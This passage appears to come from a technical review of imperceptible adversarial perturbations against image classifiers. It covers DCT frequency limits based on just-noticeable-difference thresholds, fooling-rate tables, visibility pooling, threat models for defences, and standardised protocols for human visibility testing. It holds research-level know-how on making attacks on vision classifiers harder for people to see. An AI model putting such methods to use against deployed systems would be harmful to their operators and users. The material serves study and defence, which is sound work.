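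Whether a perturbation passes also depends on the position of the block grid, even though the viewer sees the same picture. Suppose the block means alternate between +4.3 and −4.3 grey levels along a row, which is just within the limit at λ = 2. If the checker moves the grid sideways by four pixels, each block contains a step from one level to the other. The coefficient of (0, 3) is then about 11, which exceeds its limit of 7.8. Checking several grid positions catches steps that fall on the edges between blocks.

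### The frequency-band experiment

Deng and Karam confined perturbations to chosen frequency bands by setting the limits for patterns outside those bands to 0, which removes them from the perturbation. They sorted the 64 patterns into bands by the sum of their two indices. The last column of the table below gives the largest root mean square change per pixel that the limits allow at λ = 2, with every coefficient in the band at its limit.

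| Band | $k_1+k_2$ | Number of patterns | Cycles per degree | Largest change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 3 | 10 | 0 to 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Middle | 4 to 10 | 44 | 5.8 to 15.7 | 13.7 |
| High | 11 to 14 | 10 | 16.1 to 20.4 | 17.9 |
| All | 0 to 14 | 64 | 0 to 20.4 | 23.5 |

The "low" band, which is low only relative to the rest of an 8 by 8 block, includes most of the frequencies where human contrast sensitivity peaks. The band's frequencies hold only for the assumed screen viewed from 60 cm.

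Deng and Karam compared these universal perturbations with the baseline attack at ε = 10. The table gives the fooling rates for six classifiers, in per cent, on the 50,000 test photographs.

| Limit | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet152 | GoogLeNet | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit, ε = 10 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 55.1 |
| Middle band, λ = 2 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 72.8 | 60.9 |
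| Middle and high bands, λ = 2 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 |
| All bands, λ = 2 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 82.7 |

On ResNet50, the middle band alone was about as effective as the pixel-limited attack. Adding the high band raised the fooling rate by 6.8 percentage points, and adding the low band raised it by only another 1.9. On Inception v3, however, the low band added 11.4 points. The benefit of perturbing the most visible frequencies therefore depends on the classifier.

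A pixel limit of 10 allows a root mean square change of at most 10 grey levels, while the frequency limits allow up to 23.5, so some of the frequency limits' extra effectiveness may come from larger perturbations. But size cannot explain everything, because Deng and Karam report that the middle band alone worked much better than the high band alone, even though the high band allows larger changes.

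The baseline was also weaker than some other attacks under a pixel limit. Deng and Karam quote published results for two that generate the perturbation with a neural network. One fooled GoogLeNet on 90.4% of images, more than their 85.8% for all bands, and the other matched their 82.7% on Inception v3.

A perturbation made for one classifier often fools others, and including the low band did little to help with this. Deng and Karam tested each perturbation on five classifiers, including the one it was made for. Perturbations made for ResNet152 had an average fooling rate of 57.2% with the pixel limit, 75.0% with the middle and high bands, and 74.0% with all bands. Leaving out the low band raised the average for four of the five classifiers used to make the perturbations. These results are from 2020, and the classifiers are all old now.

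### Why coarse coefficients pile up at their limits

Deng and Karam plotted the distribution of the all-band perturbation's coefficients. For the block mean (0, 0) and the stripes (0, 3), many values lay exactly at the positive or negative limit. For finer patterns, fewer values lay at the limits, and the values were closer to zero.

The attack builds up its perturbation in small steps, each of which increases the classifier's errors. If a coefficient's most harmful value lies beyond its JND limit, the steps push the coefficient towards that value and clipping keeps it at the limit. A coefficient with a large enough limit can settle at its most harmful value before clipping affects it. Deng and Karam infer that coefficients settled within their limits more often in the middle and high frequency bands, while the most harmful values for some low-frequency coefficients lay outside the limits.

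Accuracy matters most for the low-frequency thresholds, because the perturbation is as large as they allow. These thresholds are also the least accurate, because the parabola sets them too high. Flattening the parabola at low frequencies would probably lower the fooling rate of perturbations that use all bands, but it would hardly affect those confined to the middle and high bands.

### Exceeding the threshold by choice

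At λ = 2, each coefficient can be up to twice the model's estimate of what people can just see. A perturbation with coefficients that large on plain grey is above the predicted threshold, even without counting the combined effect of its components.

AdvJND also allows changes above its thresholds, as does Wang and colleagues' pixel method. As published, none of the three methods keeps the perturbation below the JND, although all use the JND to determine where or at which frequencies to allow larger changes.

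Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, replaced the single multiplier with one that rises with spatial frequency $f$:

$$\lambda(f)=\lambda_l+(\lambda_h-\lambda_l)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f-f_c)}}$$

The multiplier is close to $\lambda_l$ at low frequencies, close to $\lambda_h$ at high frequencies, and halfway between the two at the cut-off $f_c$. For example, with $\lambda_l=1$, $\lambda_h=3$ and $f_c=10$ cycles per degree, it is 1.1 at 7 cycles per degree, 2 at 10 and 2.9 at 13. Deng and Karam set the three constants separately for each of six texture datasets.

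They found that raising the limits at high frequencies made the perturbation more effective without making it much more visible. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) only partly explains this, because the thresholds already account for poorer sensitivity to fine patterns. A multiplier of 3 therefore means three times the threshold at any frequency. The higher limits may be harmless for textures, which mask fine changes, but a plain wall would not mask the same perturbation. The perturbation would also be easier to see if a viewer enlarged the picture.

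In this later method, a network produces values between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies each by the limit for its pattern. The resulting coefficients never exceed their limits, so they need no clipping.

### Many changes at threshold add up

A perturbation can be visible even at λ = 1, because each threshold describes one pattern alone and a perturbation contains thousands. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, raised the same objection to thresholds for JPEG compression, because they keep any single error invisible but do not account for all the errors together.

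Watson combined the errors by pooling. He divided each error by its threshold to get a ratio $d_i$, where 1 means just noticeable, and calculated the total

$$P=\Bigl(\sum_i |d_i|^{\beta}\Bigr)^{1/\beta}$$

Watson pooled over blocks first and then over frequencies, but the two steps reduce to this formula when both use the same exponent. With $\beta=1$, the errors add up. As $\beta$ grows, the largest error counts for more, until at infinity only it matters. Watson cites experiments in which a value of about 4 described how people combine gratings of different frequencies. *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* gives a value between 3 and 4 for patterns at different places.

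With an exponent of 4, a component at half its threshold contributes 1/16 to the sum. Sixteen such components add up to 1, so the rule predicts that the group will be just noticeable.

Probability summation is one explanation for the rule. Suppose a viewer misses component $i$ with probability $e^{-|d_i|^{\beta}}$, independently of the others. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of missing everything:

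$$e^{-\sum_i |d_i|^{\beta}}=e^{-P^{\beta}}$$

The viewer then notices the whole collection as often as a single component of size $P$. At $P=1$, the viewer sees something on 63% of trials and, with guessing, answers correctly on 82% of trials in a two-choice experiment. Watson and colleagues used this criterion to measure thresholds for DCT patterns.

The 784 blocks of a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels have 50,176 coefficients in all. If every coefficient is exactly at its threshold, each ratio is 1 and the total is the fourth root of 50,176, which is about 15. At λ = 2 the total doubles to about 30. The exponent makes a large difference:

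| Pooling exponent | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 448 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 29.9 |
| Infinity | 1 | 2 |

### Why 15 thresholds is an upper estimate

The totals of 15 and 30 for an exponent of 4 are probably higher than a real perturbation would reach, partly because Deng and Karam's finer coefficients often stayed inside their limits. If the low-band coefficients are at their limits and all the others are at half their limits, the total at λ = 2 falls from 30 to 20.

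People may not combine changes across the whole picture either. Ahumada and colleagues suggested combining them over an area of 16 by 16 blocks. With the same mixture of coefficients over that area alone, the total at λ = 2 falls to about 15.

The thresholds may also already include part of the allowance for repetition. Deng and Karam's threshold for (0, 3) is only about 0.2 of the one measured with an observer for a single block, while the calculated and measured thresholds for the block mean are about equal. If the unmeasured fine patterns resemble (0, 3), pooling with measured thresholds gives a total of about 6 at λ = 1 and 12 at λ = 2, even with every coefficient at its limit. Nearly all of that total comes from the block mean and the patterns (0, 1) and (1, 0). This estimate relies on one person's thresholds for a few patterns.

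The errors from rounding pixel values to whole numbers provide a rough check on the method. If they are independent from pixel to pixel, the calculation with Deng and Karam's thresholds gives a total of about 1.1. Every stored photograph has these errors, yet people rarely notice them outside smooth gradients, where neighbouring errors line up and form bands. The method therefore seems to overestimate visibility somewhat, but probably not by enough to bring a total of 15 or 30 below 1.

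Texture raises the thresholds and so lowers the total further, but a clear sky has no texture. Watson included masking when he calculated compression steps for a well-known test photograph. To keep the pooled error for each frequency at 1, he still had to reduce most steps to between 14% and 32% of those based on single-pattern thresholds. In that photograph, pooling the errors reduced the limits more than masking raised them.

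The frequency limits still exclude some of the most visible perturbations that a pixel limit allows. At λ = 2, they allow a total of at most 30 thresholds. By the same calculation, changing each pixel by +10 or −10 at random gives a total of about 38, and changes of 10 that follow the stripes of (0, 3) in every block give about 98.

One could instead limit the total directly by dividing the whole perturbation by $P$, which brings the total to 1 because $P$ is proportional to the size of the perturbation. If every coefficient is at its limit, this has the same effect as setting λ to about 0.07. The stripes of (0, 3) would then have a coefficient of 0.26, which is less than the typical rounding error, so a strict limit on the total over the whole picture leaves almost no perturbation to store in an 8-bit file. Pooling over smaller areas, or with thresholds measured on the actual display, would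 give a more usable limit.

### Penalties on coarse changes

Other methods discourage visible changes without calculating a threshold for each frequency. In *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one coarse component and three fine ones. They chose the Haar wavelet, for which the coarse component contains the average of each 2 by 2 group of pixels. Their procedure adds up the changes to this component and tries to keep the sum small while making the perturbation mislead the classifier.

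On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the average distortion of the coarse component from 1.05 to 0.06, while the success rate fell only from 98.6% to 98.0%. The lower distortion is expected, since the penalty targets it directly. Luo and colleagues also report a better score on FID, which compares sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. They judged visibility by computed measures like these and by example pictures.

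Because the method penalizes coarse changes without setting a maximum, it can keep one that misleads the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty. It also ignores viewing distance and the shape of the CSF. Averaging over 2 by 2 pixels preserves 92% of the strength of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, so the penalty applies to them almost in full. Stripes that repeat every 2 pixels average to zero and receive no penalty, even if the viewer will enlarge the picture enough to see them well.

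*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack from ten existing ones. It takes weighted averages of their perturbed images and adjusts the weights to mislead the classifier while keeping the structural similarity index (SSIM) high. On one CIFAR-100 classifier trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average SSIM of 94.4 out of 100.

Nafi and colleagues point out that a program cannot strictly clip an image to an SSIM budget. The index depends on local means, variances and covariances together, so the program cannot clip any single value on its own. By contrast, it can clip DCT coefficients exactly in one step. However, SSIM takes account of the original image, unlike a single set of frequency thresholds.

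### Matching the image's own spectrum

Yoshida and Okuda take another approach in Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP shapes the perturbation in the DCT domain so that its strength varies across frequencies as the original image's does. This is meant to avoid grain that looks out of place in the image.

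Photographs contain most of their power at low frequencies, so this method can put large changes into coarse patterns, where Luo and colleagues penalise them. Masking is the reason it might still work. By the DCTune formula from the previous section, a change of 10% of a coefficient $c$ with the plain threshold $t$ is

$$\frac{0.1\,|c|}{|c|^{0.7}t^{0.3}}=0.1\left(\frac{|c|}{t}\right)^{0.3}$$

times the masked threshold. For a coefficient 20 times its plain threshold, this is 0.25, well below 1, though pooling would raise the total.

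The argument depends on matching the noise to the local spectrum. If the noise matches the spectrum of the whole image, noise shaped by the grass in a landscape also falls on the sky, where there is little to mask it. Matching the noise to each block's own coefficients would avoid much of this problem.

Doshisha University reports that IFAP's images resembled the originals more closely in structure and texture than those of existing methods, and that its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better. The similarity results come from computed measures, one of which gives a higher score to perturbations that match the image's spectrum. IFAP is designed to produce such perturbations, so this measure, like DASH's SSIM score, partly tests whether the method achieved its own goal.

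Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, proposed their own visibility measure because perturbations with the same Euclidean length can look very different. For instance, a concentrated patch is easier to see than a change spread over the picture. Their measure divides the length by the number of altered pixels. But if every pixel changes by 10, doubling the picture's width and height halves the measure, although a larger area of the same change is usually at least as easy to see. Pooling with an exponent of 4 also gives a lower total when a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length is spread out, but the total rises when more of the picture changes by the same amount.

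### Which frequencies mislead a classifier

A visibility limit restricts an attacker most when the harmful changes are also the visible ones. Researchers disagree about which frequencies are harmful. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that successful perturbations relied heavily on middle and high frequencies, where frequency limits allow the largest changes. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found little difference between low and high frequencies for systems that answer questions about images. With ε = 8 and 400 samples, attacks confined to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and those confined to high frequencies 82%.

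Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data and model. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that which frequencies are harmful depends on both, and that models for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. The relation between frequency and harm may also change direction. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) added the high-frequency components of adversarial images back step by step, and the models' performance first improved and then declined.

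Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images, can shift the model's vulnerability towards coarse patterns. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that, for such a model on CIFAR-10, adversarial images differed from the originals mainly at low frequencies. Visibility limits are strict around the lower and middle frequencies that people see best, so they should hamper attacks on adversarially trained models more than attacks on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues got better results on adversarially trained models with DCT thresholds, which is a reason for caution about this prediction, although their method does not test a strict limit.

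### Using the limit as a threat model

A threat model specifies the perturbations that a defence must withstand. It commonly includes every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a set limit, such as ε = 8. It could instead include every perturbation that keeps each DCT coefficient within λ times its just-noticeable-difference threshold.

The main benefit of threshold limits is that a defender would test against fine patterns that people have trouble seeing but that a small ε excludes. Deng and Karam attacked classifiers protected by a defence that Borkar, Heide and Karam had designed against universal perturbations. The table shows the percentage of images that the protected classifiers labelled correctly.

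| Perturbation | VGG16 | ResNet152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 79.0 | 67.8 |
| Pixel limit, ε = 10 | 62.5 | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| All bands, λ = 2 | 51.1 | 74.2 | 58.4 |

On VGG16, the pixel-limited perturbation caused a loss of about 4 percentage points, and the frequency-limited one caused a loss of about 15. The frequency limits also allow larger changes overall, so it is unclear whether the defence failed because of the frequencies or the size of the perturbation. Either way, protection under one limit does not reliably carry over to the other.

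The new limit is still easy to compute. A pixel limit restricts each pixel value to its own range, and frequency limits do the same for each coefficient. Both sets of permitted perturbations are therefore boxes, but the frequency box is rotated relative to the pixel box and has sides of different lengths. Defence methods that repeatedly clip pixel changes can clip coefficients instead, by transforming the perturbation before each clipping step and transforming it back afterwards.

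Neither box is a good substitute for the other. The frequency limits would need a λ of about 21 to include every perturbation that a pixel limit of 10 allows. Yet even at λ = 2, all 64 patterns could reinforce one another at a single pixel and change it by about 150 grey levels. Such a spike would be obvious on plain grey, although each of its coefficients is within its limit. A defender can exclude it by adding a moderate pixel limit or by pooling the coefficients within each block, since 64 coefficients at λ = 2 give a pooled total of 5.7 thresholds.

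A frequency limit is also more complicated for a defender to specify than a pixel limit. A value of λ defines the allowed changes only when the thresholds, luminance, pixel density and viewing distance are given, whereas ε = 8 allows the same changes in any laboratory. Results under a frequency limit are hard to compare with the many published for pixel limits, so it makes sense to report results under both.

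A low λ may exclude perturbations that real viewers would miss because texture masks them or nobody looks closely, while a high λ requires the classifier to withstand changes that people would notice, which may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Coarse limits that are too high have the same effect, so a defender should correct them before training or testing a model against the new limit.

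## Judging the whole image and the close-up

Deng and Karam showed each perturbation on the same photograph, both as a whole image and as a close-up (an enlarged crop). In the whole image, the perturbation limited by thresholds in all bands looked to them about as visible as the one with a pixel limit of ε = 10. Its texture looked stronger only in the close-up.

Low frequencies alone caused colour artefacts on the ground. Middle and high frequencies left textures that were hard to see without the close-up. The middle band produced more spirals, while the high band's pattern was sparser but intense in places.

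Deng and Karam concluded that, within the JND limits, "humans are more sensitive to the difference with low frequency components". They reasoned that the stronger fine texture hardly changed how the whole image looked, so the coarse components must matter more to a viewer.

### Other explanations for the comparison

The comparison cannot establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right, because Deng and Karam judged the example images themselves and knew which perturbation each one contained. They report no test with other observers.

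The JND limits should make coarse and fine patterns equally hard to see. At λ = 2, coarse and fine coefficients at their limits are both at twice their predicted thresholds. If the coarse ones are easier to see, their predicted thresholds are probably too high. The parabola sets coarse thresholds too high even for luminance, and a luminance threshold does not fit colour artefacts. The low-frequency artefacts may therefore come from a flaw in these limits rather than from a general property of vision.

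The close-ups also differ from the whole images in magnification, and Deng and Karam do not state the size of either. On their assumed screen, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 7.1 cm wide if each image pixel fills one screen pixel. A reader who views it at half that width sees 66 image pixels per degree instead of 33. Pattern (7, 7) then has about 41 cycles per degree, and the Ahumada-Peterson formula gives it a threshold amplitude of about 150 grey levels. A mid-grey background allows changes of only about 127 levels in either direction, so the formula predicts that the pattern is invisible at any strength.

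### Enlargement makes fine patterns easier to see

Enlarging a picture by a factor of 2 halves every spatial frequency at the eye. Pattern (7, 7) drops from 20.4 to 10.2 cycles per degree, or from 3.76 to 1.88 times the most visible frequency. At the new frequency, the calculated threshold is 2.18 cd/m², which is an amplitude of 1.6 grey levels, down from 8.6 at normal size. The table shows the frequency in cycles per degree, then the threshold amplitude in grey levels.

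| Pattern | Normal size | Enlarged twice | Enlarged four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 6.2, 0.69 | 3.1, 1.0 | 1.5, 4.8 |
| (0, 7) | 14.4, 2.2 | 7.2, 0.75 | 3.6, 0.83 |
| (7, 7) | 20.4, 8.6 | 10.2, 1.6 | 5.1, 1.0 |

The value of 4.8 comes from the parabola's error at low frequencies. With the flattened curve, the threshold for (0, 3) is about 0.68 at both enlargements, so enlarging the picture hardly changes how visible that pattern is.

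These numbers are enough to produce what Deng and Karam saw. Take a pixel-limited perturbation that changes every pixel by +10 or −10 at random. Each of its coefficients is typically about 10, which gives (0, 3) an amplitude of 1.8 grey levels and (7, 7) an amplitude of 2.5. A perturbation at the λ = 2 limits has amplitudes of 1.4 and 17.2. Dividing by the thresholds above shows how far each pattern is from being just noticeable:

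| Perturbation and pattern | Normal size | Enlarged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Random ±10, (0, 3) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Random ±10, (7, 7) | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| At the λ = 2 limits, (0, 3) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| At the λ = 2 limits, (7, 7) | 2.0 | 10.8 |

At normal size, the more visible of the two patterns is at 2.6 times its threshold in one perturbation and 2.0 times in the other, so the two perturbations should look about equally strong. When the image is enlarged to twice its size, those figures become 1.8 and 10.8. The fine coefficients in Deng and Karam's perturbation often stayed within their limits, but even at half its limit, the (7, 7) coefficient would be at 5.4 times its threshold in the enlarged image.

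The formula probably understates the effect of enlargement, because it ignores the larger area that each block then covers.

Changing the viewing distance would separate the effect of magnification from the other effects of a close-up. A crop enlarged four times and viewed from 240 cm has the same cycles per degree as the whole image viewed from 60 cm. If the texture disappears at 240 cm, magnification made it visible. If people still see it at that distance but miss it in the whole image, cropping must have helped.

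### What a crop reveals and hides

A crop directs the viewer's gaze to one part of the image. A picture 224 pixels wide covers 6.8 degrees at 60 cm, so a viewer has to look around it to inspect every part with the fovea. A crop 56 pixels wide covers 1.7 degrees at normal size and needs little searching.

Standards for testing image compression use this effect. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2020), an amendment to an international standard, the evaluator searches moving pictures for visible errors and crops a region centred on each one. ISO/IEC notes that this greatly reduces the time observers need to answer.

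Cropping also removes context. Faint mottling on a wall might pass for plaster in a crop, while the whole photograph shows that the rest of the wall is smooth. Cropping can also make the mottling easier to notice, if the viewer would have been looking at a face in the whole photograph but sees only the wall in the crop.

A crop mainly hides gradual changes across the image. Suppose a perturbation changes the red values steadily from −8 at the left edge to +8 at the right, a difference of 16 grey levels. A crop a quarter as wide contains a difference of only 4. Enlarging the crop four times spreads those 4 levels over the width that 16 covered in the whole image, so the gradient is a quarter as steep. The crop may also be slightly redder than the original throughout, but the viewer has no neighbouring area to compare it with.

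For fine patterns, the loss of area matters little compared with the gain from enlargement. With a pooling exponent of 4, keeping a quarter of the blocks lowers the pooled total by a factor of 1.4, while enlarging the image twofold lowers the threshold for DCT coefficient (7, 7) by a factor of 5.4.

The choice of crop can decide the result. ISO/IEC lets the evaluator review many sequences and keep only a small fraction of the errors found, which suits a search for the worst case. But a perturbation's designer who is free to pick any crop could choose one where the method works best.

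### How the enlargement is done

Enlarging a picture requires new pixel values between the old ones, and software calculates them in different ways. Pixel duplication turns each pixel into a square of identical pixels. Linear interpolation blends neighbouring values, and Lanczos resampling uses a weighted sum of several neighbours to produce smoother curves.

The choice of enlargement method matters most for the finest patterns. When stripes that alternate between $+a$ and $-a$ from one pixel to the next are enlarged several times, pixel duplication gives a square wave whose fundamental component has an amplitude of $1.27a$. Linear interpolation gives a triangle wave with a fundamental amplitude of $0.81a$, and Lanczos resampling gives nearly a sine wave of amplitude $a$. The same perturbation is therefore about 1.6 times as strong with duplication as with linear interpolation. For stripes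 that repeat every 8 pixels, these two methods differ by less than 3%.

Enlarging an image by duplicating its pixels is closest to leaning towards the screen, since the screen's own pixels are roughly uniform squares that look larger from nearby. It also makes the edges of the squares visible in both the original and the altered picture, so a fair comparison enlarges both in the same way.

In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) cropped pictures to half their width and height and enlarged them with Lanczos resampling. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) did the same. The standard that grew out of this work, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (2026), recommends enlarging by pixel duplication instead.

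### Enlarged patches in two attack papers

Zhang and colleagues show ten pictures altered with and without AdvJND at ε = 0.1 of the full range, or 25.5 grey levels. They enlarge the same marked region in each version of a picture. In one picture, the region is sky. FGSM leaves distinct noise there, I-FGSM leaves finer noise, and the AdvJND versions leave less than either.

This is good evidence about that patch, because every version shows the same part of the same picture. But AdvJND moves changes out of smooth areas, so its sky should look clean almost by design, and a patch of grass is a harder test. In the earlier example, where thresholds range from 3 on plain areas to 16.4 in dark grass, FGSM with AdvJND at ε = 25.5 would change a plain pixel by 0.2 grey levels, which rounding to whole numbers removes. It would change the pixel in dark grass by the full 25.5, well above that pixel's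 threshold.

Wang and colleagues open with a picture altered by DIM and see clear artefacts when they zoom in on a patch. They later advise readers to zoom in when comparing DIM with the paper's own methods. Zooming in reveals DIM's artefacts and can help a reader rank the methods at that magnification, but it does not show that people would notice DIM's changes at normal size.

The same advice to zoom in weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that the changes made by their DCT method are almost imperceptible, because zooming in exposes the fine patterns where the method's thresholds allow larger changes. They don't specify the magnification, screen or viewing distance. They also don't state the screen or distance used in their rating test, so readers cannot match its scores to any of the enlarged views.

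### Flicker and amplified differences

Image-coding researchers have a similar problem, since good compression leaves errors too faint to distinguish with ordinary quality ratings. They have developed standard methods for inspecting images more strictly.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Advanced image coding and evaluation* (2015), also known as JPEG AIC-2, tests whether observers can tell a compressed picture from the original. It was written for compression that users should never notice, inside displays and the cables that feed them. One of its two protocols shows the pictures without flicker. The other alternates the compressed picture with the original in the same place, so any visible difference flickers. Both use forced choice and set the JND at 75% correct.

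*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, published in 2021, combined flicker with two other aids, enlargement and amplified differences. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) examined each aid alone and in every combination, with flicker at 8 Hz. The 2026 standard, known as JPEG AIC-3, uses all three. Observers see two compressed versions of a picture side by side and choose the one that differs more from the original, or answer "not sure". ISO/IEC specifies a boosted and a plain form of the comparison:

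| | Boosted comparison | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the original | Automatic, every 100 ms | By button, at most twice a second |
| Enlargement | Optional, twice | None |
| Pixel differences | Optionally doubled | Unchanged |
| Viewing time | 8 seconds, then 3 more to answer | 30 seconds |
| Share of all answers | 80% | 20% |

The boosted answers make small differences measurable, and the plain answers supply the scale for normal viewing. Testolina and colleagues tested the method on 250 compressed pictures at distortion levels about 0.25 JND apart. In the plain comparison, observers picked the compressed picture over the original 75% of the time at level 4, or 1 JND. With all three aids, they reached 75% near level 2. Testolina and colleagues expect the threshold of the older flicker test to fall between these two levels.

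The aids also save time. *AIC-3 and HDR image quality assessment* (Sneyers, Jenadeleh and Saupe, 2025) describes a laboratory test on high-dynamic-range pictures, in which the boosted form used flicker and twofold enlargement. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average answering time for pairs one, two or five distortion levels apart.

| Difference in level | Boosted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
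| 1 | 63.7%, 5.7 s | 56.0%, 10.8 s |
| 2 | 86.5%, 4.7 s | 72.0%, 9.4 s |
| 5 | 98.5%, 3.1 s | 97.7%, 5.9 s |

No single number converts a boosted result into a plain one. Testolina and colleagues found that boosting raised scores by a factor of about 2 overall, but the best-fitting conversion differed for every combination of picture and compression method. In an example from Sneyers and colleagues, a difference of 0.5 JND in plain viewing could become 1.5 JND when boosted.

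The conversion will likely differ again for adversarial perturbations. ISO/IEC designed the 2026 method for compression errors and does not promise that it suits other distortions. Researchers studying perturbations could still use the procedure, but they would have to collect both kinds of answers to find the conversion for perturbations.

### Each aid exposes different changes

Enlarging an image mainly exposes fine patterns, while flickering between it and the original helps most with coarse ones. The eye's low sensitivity to coarse patterns fades when they flicker at about 3 Hz or faster. ISO/IEC describes its alternation as 10 Hz, but it counts every switch between the two images. A full cycle takes 200 ms, so the perturbation flickers at 5 Hz, which is still above that rate.

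Flicker on the whole image therefore reveals changes that close-ups miss. The gradual red shift that a crop hides would make the two sides of the picture pulse in opposite directions.

Amplifying every pixel change by the same factor also multiplies every DCT coefficient of the perturbation by that factor, so doubling a perturbation made at λ = 1 produces one at λ = 2. If people cannot see the doubled version, the original has a safety margin of at least 2 at that viewing size. If they can see it, they may or may not be able to see the original.

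Amplification can fail in very bright or dark areas. If a perturbation raises a pixel from 250 to 254, doubling the change should raise it to 258. The maximum in an 8-bit file is 255, so the amplified change is 5 grey levels instead of 8.

These tests may be stricter than ordinary viewing requires. Sneyers and colleagues call the older flicker test a rather strict criterion. Sudhama, Deas and colleagues (2017) tested the same compression methods with flicker and with a more realistic motion task, and found that viewers were often less sensitive to errors in the motion task. Au, Allison and Wilcox (2025), in *Forced Choice Methods for Assessing Visual Fidelity*, call the flicker test rigorous but say its heightened sensitivity may be a concern.

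People who see an adversarially perturbed photograph seldom have the original, so they can't alternate between the two as a flicker test does. Anyone who has both files can subtract one from the other and find any change, visible or not. A flicker test is therefore best treated as a search for weak points rather than a model of what ordinary viewers will notice.

### A procedure for judging both sizes

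The viewing distance and the screen together fix the number of pixels per degree. ISO/IEC calculates the distance $D$ that gives a chosen number $n$ of pixels per degree from the screen's width $W$ and its horizontal pixel count $H$:

$$D=\frac{n\,W}{H\tan 1^\circ}$$

The 2020 amendment uses 30 pixels per degree for ordinary displays, because people doing detailed work on computers and phones are closer to the screen than people watching television. It uses 60 for high-dynamic-range displays and allows 60 for large televisions that would be uncomfortable to watch up close. On Deng and Karam's screen, 30 pixels per degree corresponds to 55 cm, close to the 60 cm they assume.

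A phone with 460 pixels per inch would have to be viewed from 9.5 cm to give 30 pixels per degree. ISO/IEC sets a minimum distance of 12 cm, because people have trouble focusing any closer, and at that distance the phone has about 38 pixels per degree. At a more usual 30 cm, it has about 95 pixels per degree, and pattern (7, 7) reaches 59 cycles per degree, which is beyond the average limit of human resolution. A perturbation that is invisible on the phone may therefore be obvious on a desktop screen.

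With these quantities fixed, the inspection can go in this order:

1. State who will look at the picture, on what screen, at what distance and at what size. Small pictures need particular care. A viewer who opens a 224-pixel picture at the full height of a screen with 1,080 rows enlarges it 4.8 times, so for that viewer a fivefold close-up is close to the normal size.
2. Judge the whole image at that size first. Someone who has already seen the pattern in a close-up knows what to search for. If the stated size is one screen pixel per image pixel, check that the operating system or browser is not scaling the picture.
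3. Choose the crops by a rule set in advance. One could take the plainest area, the area where the perturbation exceeds its thresholds most, and an area picked at random.
4. Enlarge each crop two and four times by pixel duplication, and enlarge the original in the same way.
5. Alternate the whole image with the original to look for coarse changes that the crops would hide.
6. Report every result with its magnification, method of enlargement and image pixels per degree.

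The pixels-per-degree figure should count pixels of the image, not of the screen. On Deng and Karam's screen at 60 cm, the whole image has 33 image pixels per degree, a crop enlarged twice has 16.5, and a crop enlarged four times has about 8. A result might be reported as "not noticed at 33 pixels per degree without the original, visible at 8". This is more useful than calling the perturbation imperceptible, because readers can work out whether the result applies to another screen.

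### Limits for viewers who enlarge the picture

If the intended viewers can zoom in, testing at normal size is not enough, and the thresholds also need to be recalculated. The safe limit for each pattern is its lowest threshold across the magnifications the viewers may use.

Suppose viewers can magnify the picture by a factor of up to four. The stripes of pattern (0, 7) reach the most visible frequency at a magnification of 2.7, where their threshold falls to 0.68 grey levels. Pattern (7, 7) reaches it at 3.8, with a threshold of 0.97. If the curve is flattened for coarse patterns, all 64 thresholds lie between 0.68 and 0.97 grey levels.

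At normal size, the threshold amplitude for frequency (7, 7) is more than 12 times that for (0, 3), which is why frequency limits allow strong fine patterns. If viewers can zoom in freely up to 4×, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Frequency thresholds therefore have a large advantage over a uniform limit only when the viewer can't enlarge the picture or move closer to it.

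## Testing visibility with human observers

To check a calculated threshold, researchers have to show altered pictures to people who did not make them. Neither Deng and Karam nor Sharma and colleagues report such a test. Other groups have tested observers, mostly with perturbations under a pixel limit, and their results show that such a limit tracks visibility poorly. Their methods also show what a test of frequency limits would need.

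### Turning up a change until someone notices

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, let observers increase a change until they could just see it. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and altered each one in ten ways, which they call directions. If $x_0$ is the original and $v$ the direction, the observer sees

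$$x = x_0 + a\,v$$

and controls the scale $a$.

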